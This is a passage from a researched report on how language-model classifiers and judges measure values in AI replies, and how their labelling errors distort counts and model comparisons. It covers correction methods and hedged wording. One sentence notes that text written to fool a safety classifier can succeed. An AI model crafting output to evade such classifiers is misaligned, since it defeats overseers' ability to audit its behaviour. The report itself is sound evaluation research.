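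*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gives the smaller model the step that CLAVE reserves for the larger one. GPT-4.1-mini detects which Schwartz values are present, and the larger GPT-4.1 then decides whether the text endorses or discourages each of them. On 240 examples, the pair's agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha. That is respectable, since two people reached 0.75 on detection alone. But GPT-4.1 can't recover a value that GPT-4.1-mini has missed.

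### Tests since 2024

Training on familiar text still gives classifiers an advantage, even though general models and training methods have improved since ValEval. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared DeBERTa classifiers with prompted models of 12 to 123 billion parameters, again using news articles and party manifestos. Their main score, macro-F1, penalizes both misses and false labels and weights rare and common values equally. The best DeBERTa classifier, with 184 million parameters, scored 0.314, and the best prompted model scored 0.241.

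Neither score is high. For humility and two other values, no system reached 0.18. The comparison also favours DeBERTa, which was trained on nearly 45,000 sentences from the same corpus, while the large models received definitions but no labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso call the large models' scores a floor. They didn't test the classifiers on any other corpus, so their result is much like ValEval's results on familiar text.

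People wrote those articles and manifestos, and models write differently. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o labeled short morals drawn from stories with Schwartz values. It assigned no value to 35.9% of the morals written by people, but to only 2.6% of those written by GPT-4o. When Google's Gemini did the labeling, the shares were 4.8% and 0.1%. A classifier trained on human writing therefore has to handle a different mix of values, as well as a different style, in a model's replies. Researchers still use such classifiers on model output. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, relied on a DeBERTa value classifier to detect values in a chat model's replies.

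In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) applied ValueLlama to text far from its training data, using it to choose the main Schwartz value in Russian texts, many of them about sensitive topics. GPT-4.1-mini also labelled 43,165 of these texts, and the two models chose the same value for 14,516 of them, about a third. Some disagreement was built into the comparison because GPT-4.1-mini could answer that no value was present. The agreement rate also doesn't show which model was right when they differed.

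The researchers selected 1,000 texts on which the models agreed and showed each to two people. At least one person chose the same value as the models for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. Keeping only the labels on which two different measuring models agree might therefore be a decent way to find clear examples. But it would skew counts of how often each value appears, because the models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama labelled as power and only 19% of those it labelled as stimulation.

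Chetvergov and colleagues then gave the 1,000 texts to 20 other models, which chose the reference value 68% of the time on average. The errors were often one-sided. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. The first mistake amounts to classifying a demand for equal treatment as a wish to be kind. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made it 80% of the time, while the most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, mostly avoided such confusions. Two auditors using different measuring models could therefore report quite different values for the same replies.

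Small models also have more trouble with ambiguous cases, though size is only a rough guide. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether model-written replies complied with a stated value principle. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, was right in 83.6% of clear cases and 49.0% of ambiguous ones. It recognised only 6.5% of the ambiguous violations, while reporting an average confidence of 97%. The four-billion-parameter version was right in 99.3% of clear cases and 89.2% of ambiguous ones, compared with 86.1% of ambiguous cases for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a far more capable model. But three other strong models had set the reference labels by consensus, so a lower score may partly reflect a different standard for what counts as a violation.

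### Ranking instead of rating

Comparing texts may be easier for a measuring model than scoring one in isolation. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each Schwartz value, from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, some models scored the text as supporting a value while others scored it as opposing the same value.

The researchers then had each model rank a text among anchors, which are texts whose intensity they had already estimated. They converted the rankings into scores with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. In this model, every text has an intensity θ, and the probability that a text comes first in a group is exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over the group. For example, a text with an intensity of 1 should come first about 67% of the time against two anchors with intensities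 of 0 and −1. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining texts, and so on. With the anchors' intensities fixed, the text's score is the value of θ that best fits the rankings it received.

Ranking reduced disagreement about the sign from 48% to 29% of texts. It also brought the scores closer to human labels, raising the share with the correct sign from 82.5% to 86.8%. That makes it an easy improvement for anyone who has to use a weaker judge. The anchors come from existing datasets, though, so a judge may still have to compare a new model's long reply with short, very different texts.

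### Stronger writers

ValEval cannot show how a classifier's accuracy changes as the model it measures improves. Alpaca-7B, a weak model even in 2024, wrote the familiar social-risk replies, and various other models wrote the new ones. The scenarios and the models changed together, so either change may have caused some of the collapse. A cleaner test would compare one classifier's accuracy on weak and strong models' replies to the same questions.

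Singh, Xu and colleagues ran a similar test for correctness in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025). They sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to tell the correct solution from the incorrect one in a pair. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style.

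Every judge trained on weak models' solutions was less accurate on strong models' solutions to the same questions. This held for three base models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and for three training methods. Retraining on strong models' solutions always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Part of the problem was that the text was unfamiliar, since judges trained on strong solutions usually lost accuracy on weak ones too. But those losses were smaller on the maths problems, which suggests that strong models' solutions were also harder to judge.

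It is uncertain how far this applies to values. A judge may need mathematical skill to find a subtle error in a strong model's wrong proof. Identifying the values in a reply to an ordinary user seldom takes that much skill, so the writer's ability may have a smaller effect. The effect of unfamiliar style should carry over more directly, and the remedy is the same. Developers should retrain, or at least recheck, a value classifier on replies from each new model they want to measure. This does not address deliberate evasion, and text written to fool a safety classifier can succeed.

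Some values are hard to recognise even when the reader is as capable as the writer. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, had one copy of a model describe a value within a type of social relationship and another copy guess the value. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models recognised values well overall. They did worst on self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's theory that covers power and achievement, especially in relationships based on sharing. A smaller classifier that struggles with such texts may be no worse at recognising their values than the model that wrote them.

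An apparent classifier error can also be a mistake by the model that wrote the text. Wu and colleagues had models write replies that complied with or violated a principle, then judge the replies without seeing the intended label. Human reviewers examined 200 cases where the judgment differed from that label. In 164 of them, the reply didn't follow the writing instruction, and in 30 the judge had wrongly reversed the label. Researchers will therefore tend to underestimate a classifier if they score it against the value a writer was assigned without checking that the text expresses it.

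Researchers already rely on older models to measure the values of newer ones. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score the values in replies from ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared GPT-4o's scores with those of another judge model and three human annotators, and every pair had a correlation between 0.735 and 0.804. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can score this kind of reply, but an overall correlation could stay high even if it scored GPT-5.6 Sol noticeably less accurately than the other nine models.

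## How labelling errors distort rates and comparisons

GPT-4o's scores correlated well with human scores across ten models, but that doesn't show that counts based on its labels would be accurate, or that it would measure the size of a difference between two models correctly. Yeste and Rosso tested both for small classifiers. Experts had labelled 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos with Schwartz's 19 values, and the researchers counted how often a group of DeBERTa classifiers found each value in the same sentences. The arithmetic that explains their results also applies to a chat assistant's replies, although the exact figures don't.

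### The threshold decides the count

At the default threshold, a probability of 0.5, the classifiers found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did.

Researchers who compete on benchmarks usually choose the threshold with the best macro-F1 score instead. With that threshold, the same classifiers overcounted mentions by 28%. F1 doesn't count sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so labelling generously improves the score when a value is rare. In data reserved for tuning, only 18% to 20% of the sentences with probabilities near this threshold expressed the value, so about four in five labels there would be wrong.

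The thresholds that matched the annotators' frequency of labelling brought the total count within 1%, but their macro-F1 score was almost exactly the same as that of the thresholds that overcounted by 28%. An auditor therefore can't tell from a benchmark score whether a classifier's counts are right.

Matching also depends on the new texts being similar to the labelled sample. When Yeste and Rosso checked the nine source languages separately, each language's total under the matched thresholds was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A new AI model's replies probably differ from news and manifestos more than the languages differ from each other.

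Prompted judges often give only a yes or a no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Gemma-2-9B overcounted by 61% with one prompting method and 86% with another, but undercounted by 54% after fine-tuning on the training labels. Some of the extra mentions it counted may be real, since the experts' labels leave out secondary values.

### Why differences shrink

A comparison can be wrong even when the total is correct. The share of texts that a classifier labels includes both the texts it labels correctly and those it labels falsely.

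labelled share = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

Here TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Rearranging gives:

labelled share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × prevalence

If the error rates are the same in two groups of texts, subtracting one group's labelled share from the other's removes the first term:

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier flags half of the sentences that express the value and mistakenly flags 5% of the others. In the manifestos, it flags 7% of sentences correctly and 4.3% by mistake, so the measured rate is 11.3%. In the news, it flags 3% correctly and 4.7% by mistake, so the measured rate is 7.7%. The average of the two rates is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%, but the difference between them is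 3.6 points instead of 8.

A classifier can miss a value only where it is present, so misses lower the count more in the group with more of the value. It can falsely report the value only where it is absent, so false labels raise the count more in the group with less of it. Both errors shrink the measured difference between the groups.

This kind of shrinkage can't reverse a ranking as long as the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate, but it does make differences harder to detect. In the example, an investigator would need about five times as many texts to establish the 3.6-point difference as the 8-point one.

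In the actual data, differences between languages shrank at every threshold. A 10-point difference was measured as 5.8 points on average with the matched thresholds and 3.8 with the default threshold. The experts' labels showed 126 statistically significant differences between languages, but only 49% of them were detected with the matched thresholds.

A much larger test of general models as labellers also found that they missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest, with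 about one billion parameters, did so for half.

Newer models would presumably do better, but accuracy was a poor predictor of which conclusions would be wrong. The best predictor was how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts. Ideology is probably the closest of these tasks to values.

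### When error rates differ between models

The shrinkage rule assumes equal error rates, but Yeste and Rosso found that their classifiers' error rates were often unequal. The classifiers wrongly labelled 8.1% of sentences in manifestos as expressing concern for equality and justice (one of Schwartz's forms of universalism), compared with 2.8% in news. They also detected 55% of the sentences that did express it in manifestos, compared with 41% in news.

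Manifestos do express this value more often than news, so the extra labels enlarged a difference that would otherwise have shrunk. Across all 19 values, the differences between manifestos and news kept 96% of their size because two errors happened to cancel out. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out when comparing two AI models.

Investigators can try to correct a count by reversing the formula for the labelled share:

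corrected prevalence = (labelled share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for use in medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. They show that it still works when prevalence differs between the texts used to estimate the error rates and the texts being measured, provided the error rates are the same in both.

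Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each express a value in 20% of their replies. The classifier has a 5% false positive rate on both, but it detects 80% of the weaker model's expressions of the value and only 55% of the stronger model's, perhaps because the stronger model hedges more.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
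| Share the classifier labels | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Corrected with the weaker model's error rates | 20% | 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The uncorrected counts show a difference between the models that doesn't exist. An auditor who tried to correct them by applying the weaker model's error rates to both models would make the difference larger. A larger sample would make the wrong answer look more certain. Without human labels for each model, Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models can't rule out this kind of error.

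Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake. In the terms used here, the error in the corrected prevalence is:

[prevalence × (gap in TPR) + (1 − prevalence) × (gap in FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

Each gap is the measured model's rate minus the borrowed rate, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. In the invented example, the formula gives 0.20 × (−0.25) / 0.75, or −6.7 points. When a value is rare, small differences in the false positive rate matter most. At a prevalence of 20%, a one-point gap in the false positive rate has four times the effect of a one-point gap in the true positive rate, and at 2% it has 49 times the effect.

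Fiedler found a real case in which such errors reversed a comparison, though the comparison was of accuracy, not values. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A larger model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

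Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so an investigator would have been confident of the wrong answer. The study shows that a judge can be larger than both models and still make very different errors on each. It doesn't establish why Mistral Large had so much more trouble with Gemma's reasoning.

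Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between the two figures. This is a sensible minimum, since TPR − FPR determines how much labelling errors shrink differences. But similar figures don't guarantee a good comparison. On maths questions, the figures for Gemma and Qwen differed by an amount that could be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

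Yeste and Rosso had the same problem with shared corrections. Concern for equality and justice was 10.2 points more common in manifestos than in news, and the correction increased this difference to 30.4 points. When prompted with examples, Gemma-2-9B reversed the difference for stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement. Experts found stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, while Gemma-2-9B found it in 1.7% and 4.9%. If Gemma-2-9B's error rates had been the same for both kinds of text, this reversal could have happened only if it was worse than guessing.

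Significance tests offer little protection against labelling errors, because they usually account only for the choice of texts. When Yeste and Rosso averaged the classifiers' calibrated probabilities instead of counting labels, they got the correct total and found 13 significant differences between manifestos and news, but five of these weren't significant in the experts' labels.

### Correcting each group with its own labels

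It is more reliable to have people label a random sample from every group and measure the classifier's error on that sample. *Prediction-powered inference* adds the average difference on the sample (human labels minus the classifier's labels) to the classifier's estimate for all of the group's texts.

In the invented example, suppose the classifier finds the value in 15% of the stronger model's 100,000 replies. People then read 300 of the 100,000 and find the value in 60 (20%), while the classifier found it in 45 of those 300 (15%). The average difference is 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 20%. This correction doesn't require knowing whether the classifier missed hedged expressions or made some other mistake, but the sample must come from the model being measured and the human labels must be right.

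The table compares this method with the others on the differences between languages. "Clear differences" are the 126 that were significant in the experts' labels.

| Method | Total mentions | A 10-point difference reads as | Clear differences found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Default threshold | 39% too few | 3.8 points | 42% |
| Threshold with the best macro-F1 | 28% too many | 6.9 points | 52% |
| Threshold matched to annotators | 1% too many | 5.8 points | 49% |
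| Matched threshold, shared correction | 4% too many | 16.0 points | 37% |
| Prediction-powered inference | correct | not reported | 86% |

The human labels alone were enough to detect 74% of the clear differences. The classifier therefore added information, but most of the improvement over plain counts came from having human labels for every language. Some of the improvement may also reflect the habits of each language's annotation team, because if a team labels generously, the correction reproduces that tendency along with any real difference in the texts.

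Reaching 86% required about 58 labelled documents per language, each containing many sentences. With about 22 documents per language, prediction-powered inference found 60% of the clear differences, compared with 51% for plain counts. With about six, it did worse than plain counts because the correction was too noisy.

Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic about such corrections. They tested two related methods, which brought false discoveries down to the expected level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. When they used only 100 human labels, the rate of false discoveries was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid reporting a false difference may therefore do well to use only a small human-labelled sample.

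Prediction-powered inference also can't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. When the judge's verdicts contain so little information, the method relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma seems to have done unusually well on those.

### How many human labels a classifier can replace

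If every new model needs its own human labels, a classifier is worth using only if it greatly reduces the number needed. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt derive a limit on this reduction for yes-or-no labels on randomly sampled texts. The limit applies to correction methods that are right on average without assuming anything about how the classifier errs. Even with unlimited classifier labels, the share of human labels that such a method can save is at most the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones. The best version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit, so no other method of this kind can save more.

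Their main theorem is that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation can't exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge grades 85 of those 100 answers correctly and 15 incorrectly. Even if the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, it also rejects 15 correct ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. In this case the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true labels is one third, and the judge saves at most a third of the human labels.

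Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, which has judges choose the better of two chat replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings were below half except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. The savings were often well below half, even when the judge was stronger than the model it evaluated.

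This theorem doesn't carry over directly from correctness to values. It compares the judge's accuracy with the evaluated model's score, which measures ability on a test of knowledge. When the label is "expresses honesty", the score is the share of replies that express honesty. A model that expresses honesty in 90% of its replies isn't necessarily more capable than one that does so in 20%, so the limit doesn't apply merely because the evaluated model is more capable than the judge.

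The same mathematics applies to values, but the condition means something different. Swapping "present" and "absent" changes neither the classifier's accuracy nor its correlation with the human labels, so a classifier can at best halve the number of human labels needed whenever it is no more accurate than a program that always gives the more common answer. Beating that program is harder for rare values than for common ones. If 5% of replies express a value, a program that always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time. A classifier with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% is right 93% of the time, and it would save only about 14% of the human labels.

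For more common values, a good classifier can save more than half of the human labels. In the invented example, it would save at most 56% for the weaker model and 31% for the stronger one. Lower accuracy on the stronger model's text would therefore distort the plain count and also increase the number of human labels needed to correct it.

A high agreement rate doesn't prevent these problems. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with the correct labels 90% of the time and still overstate or understate a model's score by 10 points. Two models would then have to differ by more than 20 points before the agreement rate alone guaranteed the right order. That is the worst case, and purely random errors are much less harmful. In one of their simulations, a judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time, and otherwise chose a wrong one at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.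 For comparing values, it therefore matters most whether the errors depend on the model that wrote the text.

In the MMLU experiments, judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts always saved more labels, but still fewer than half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also exempt tasks in which judging is much easier than performing, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. Recognising a value in an ordinary reply may well belong to the first group, but it belongs to the second only if the training examples resemble the new model's replies.

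### Judges with bounded error rates

The limit also applies only to methods that are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows a small bias so that its estimates vary less from sample to sample. The method chooses the combination of prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate that best fits all the human and judge labels together. It restricts the error rates to a plausible range, which it calculates from the human labels for the same model.

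Suppose people find a value in 60 replies and the classifier catches it in 33 of them. The best estimate of the true positive rate is 55%, and the researchers' usual setting would restrict it to roughly 48% to 62%. This limit prevents the method from using an implausible error rate to explain an odd sample.

The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe replies. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for texts on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. This error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the largest reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more human labels. An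 auditor would still have to read a substantial sample from each model.

These results provide little evidence about smaller judges, because the judges in the main tests were much larger than the models they measured. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged Alpaca-7B. The method also depends on the ranges being right. If an auditor took them from an older model and the classifier missed more of the new model's expressions, the estimate would stay biased however many labels the classifier added. Shen and colleagues list the transfer of error rates between tasks as future work.

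Auditors sometimes need to show only that the rate of an undesirable value is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. The test converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the share of texts the judge may flag, then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model endorses domination in fewer than 5% of its replies. The classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so it would flag 13.5% of replies from a model at the 5% limit. The auditor has 10,000 classifier labels and 400 human labels, 20 of them positive. To limit the chance of wrongly passing a model to 5%, the formula lowers the permitted share of flags to about 10.9%. But the classifier would flag 10% of replies even if the model never endorsed domination. A model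 that endorsed domination in about 1.3% of its replies would therefore have only an even chance of passing.

If the auditor knew the classifier's error rates exactly, a model with a true rate of 4.2% would have the same chance. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", and it affected every practical method they tried in their simulations. If the auditor ignored the classifier and tested the 400 human labels directly, the true rate giving that chance would be about 3.2%. With this classifier and sample, the auditor would do better to rely on the human labels alone.

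## Hedged and indirect wording

A classifier's true positive rate can fall from one model to the next simply because the newer model expresses its values less plainly. Suppose a user is selling a car whose gearbox sometimes slips, and asks whether to clean the car, take better photos, lower the price or clear the warning light before buyers arrive. "Be honest about the gearbox" would be easy to label. A model could also express honesty in less direct ways:

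- With a qualification: "It would perhaps be fairer to mention the gearbox, though some would leave that to the buyer's inspection."
- By implication: "Put the mechanic's repair quote on the passenger seat, next to the service records."
- By omission: "Clean it, take the photos in daylight and ask a little less than for similar cars."

The qualified reply mentions the consideration explicitly, so the reader only has to decide whether such a lukewarm commitment counts. The implied one never mentions honesty, so the reader has to work out why the quote is on the seat. The reply with the omission doesn't mention the warning light, and readers can notice that only if they have read the question. Even then, the omission is weak evidence of honesty, because the model may just have skipped that point.

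Rewording alone made the small models in ValEval somewhat less accurate. Researchers have tested hedges and omissions more directly, but they mostly asked whether an answer was correct rather than which values it expressed.

### Hedges around correct answers

*Epistemic markers* are words that signal how sure a writer is. They include strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether these markers sway an LLM judge when the content stays the same. GPT-4o inserted common markers into existing answers, and people then checked the results and made them sound natural.

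In the single test, a judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to mark the model's answer correct or incorrect. In the paired test, it received an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, and had to pick the correct one. The table shows the results when weakeners were present. The acceptance figures are calculated from the published error rates on 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 84% of which people had marked correct.

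| Judge | Single test: plain answers accepted | Single test: hedged answers accepted | Paired test: accuracy, both plain | Paired test: accuracy, correct one hedged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 42% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85% | 81% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72% | 67% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74% | 76% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 64% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

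All five judges marked down hedged responses in the paired test. In the single test, all but GPT-4-turbo did the same. It accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers once they contained a hedge. Stronger judges usually did better, but in the single test GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell far more than Llama-3-70B's. GPT-4o's drop also depended on which model wrote the answers. It was 19 percentage points for GPT-4's answers and 6.6 for those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

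Hedging barely affected human accuracy. Nine annotators judged 100 items, with three annotators for each version, and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but the results make it very unlikely that hedging lowers human accuracy as much as it lowered Llama-3-8B's.

The hedges mostly made Llama-3-8B stricter, without greatly reducing its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It accepted 95% of correct plain answers and 53% of incorrect ones, a difference of 42 points. With hedges, it accepted 48% and 13%, a difference of 35 points. The effect resembles a change of threshold, so an auditor could largely correct for it using error rates measured on hedged text. With error rates from plain text, the Rogan-Gladen correction formula would give GPT-4's hedged answers an impossible accuracy of minus 26%.

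Hedges could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, the figure fell to 22.8%. An auditor relying on those verdicts would have concluded that GPT-4o, the more capable model, was much worse.

All five judge models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results for these particular judges are out of date. The hedges were also fairly crude. The researchers added general disclaimers to factual answers, whereas a skilled writer might qualify one part of a recommendation and firmly endorse the rest.

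### Removed hedges and missing conditions

Newer judges did well on most pairs in a test where the hedge changed the meaning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges pairs of answers to questions from fields such as medicine, law and science. One answer was sound, and GPT-4o had planted an error in the other. In *overclaiming* cases, it removed the hedges, turning a qualified statement into an absolute one. In *omission* cases, it deleted an essential condition, such as a medical contraindication or a legal exception.

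There were 523 overclaiming pairs and 523 omission pairs. With the sound answer shown first, all seven judges chose correctly on about 93% of each kind. The researchers then looked more closely at the hard pairs, which at least one judge had gotten wrong. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro make a separate set of 139 pairs harder, without regard to which ones the judges had failed. Guessing would score 50% on every set.

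| Judge | Overclaiming, hard pairs | Omission, hard pairs | All errors, separate set | Omission, separate set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 59.2% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8% | 61.5% | 71.2% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.4% | 56.4% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% | 64.1% | 59.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
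| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 56.7% |

The larger OpenAI and Google models detected missing hedges more often than the smaller ones, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models were not consistently better or worse at detecting omissions. Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on the separate set but chose correctly in only 36.7% of its omission pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions.

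GPT-4o-mini scored 51.7% on omissions, which is about chance, and it beat Sonnet 4.5 only because Sonnet 4.5 scored below chance. The separate set contains just 30 omission pairs, so most of these scores are also statistically compatible with guessing. These results therefore don't show that weaker judges are better at noticing omissions.

If the low scores are real, the way Gemini 2.5 Pro hardened the pairs may explain them. It added one or two correct statements to the flawed answer and put a minor flaw in the sound one. The judges may have given more weight to the added facts than to the missing condition. Something similar could happen with values. A reply that discusses fairness, kindness and prudence at length may seem so thoughtful that a judge doesn't notice it never mentions honesty.

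### What a judge has to be shown

The judges saw the complete answer in each pair next to the incomplete one, a comparison that a value classifier can rarely make. Anyone reading a single reply needs another source to know what it leaves out.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much such material matters by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source. In one example, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. When the judge read only this reply, it found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot. A value classifier without the passages might well have labelled the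 reply as humble or intellectually honest.

The researchers also had three judges check 1,100 claims and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left unflagged. Without the source documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.575, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.587, where chance is 0.5. With the documents, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Providing the documents raised scores by about 0.20, while switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Opus 4.8 without them raised the score by about 0.01 and cost 10 to 17 times as much.

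This is good evidence that a stronger judge can't make up for missing information, but it concerns unsupported claims in general, not omissions. Kumar and colleagues expected the source to help most with omissions in translations from English into German and Russian. Instead, the judge found fewer of the marked errors when it had the source, by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. The researchers suspect that the source shifted the judge towards comparing meanings in a language it reads less well.

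For values, the closest equivalent to a source is the conversation, along with any instructions the developer gave the model. The car seller's question, for example, lets an auditor notice the silence about the warning light. Shortening the source worked well for checking claims. A judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full text. Shortening the conversation in the same way would save money but would probably fail for omissions, because a consideration the reply never mentions has no claim to match with source sentences.

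Giving the judge an ideal reply in place of the conversation is also risky. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check summaries against news articles. When they added a human-written summary to each article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge flagged many more correct sentences, probably because the human summary happened not to cover them. A personal dilemma also has many acceptable replies, so a judge given one ideal reply for comparison might report every departure from it as a missing value.

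### Counting an ambiguous answer

A judge that understands a hedge still needs a rule for counting it. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on that rule. The researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on replies revised to fit one of four sets of principles. Three sets came from ethical theories that focus on consequences, duties or virtues. The fourth, called "Subordinate", described an agent that accepts human authority and doesn't choose its own goals.

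They then asked each model whether it would say things like "I should listen to direction from my superiors". Claude Sonnet 4 classified each answer as agreeing with the outlook in question, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. On 60 statements about deference to authority, the version of the Subordinate model trained on a broad range of safety topics gave ambiguous answers 62% of the time.

The table compares it with the other broadly trained models. The last two columns show the level of deference recalculated under different rules for the ambiguous answers.

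| Principles used in training | Deferential | Not deferential | Ambiguous | Deferential, if ambiguous answers are left out | Deferential, if each counts as half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subordinate | 33% | 5% | 62% | 87% | 64% |
| Virtues | 45% | 43% | 12% | 51% | 51% |
| Consequences | 43% | 32% | 25% | 58% | 56% |
| Duties | 53% | 43% | 3% | 55% | 55% |

The Subordinate model's rank for deference depends on how hedged answers are scored. If a hedge counts as no deference, the model scores 33%, the lowest of the four. If hedged answers are excluded, it scores 87%, the highest. It also ranks first if a hedge counts half as much as a clear expression of deference, a weight of 0.5. It ranks last at weights below about 0.23 and first at weights above about 0.34.

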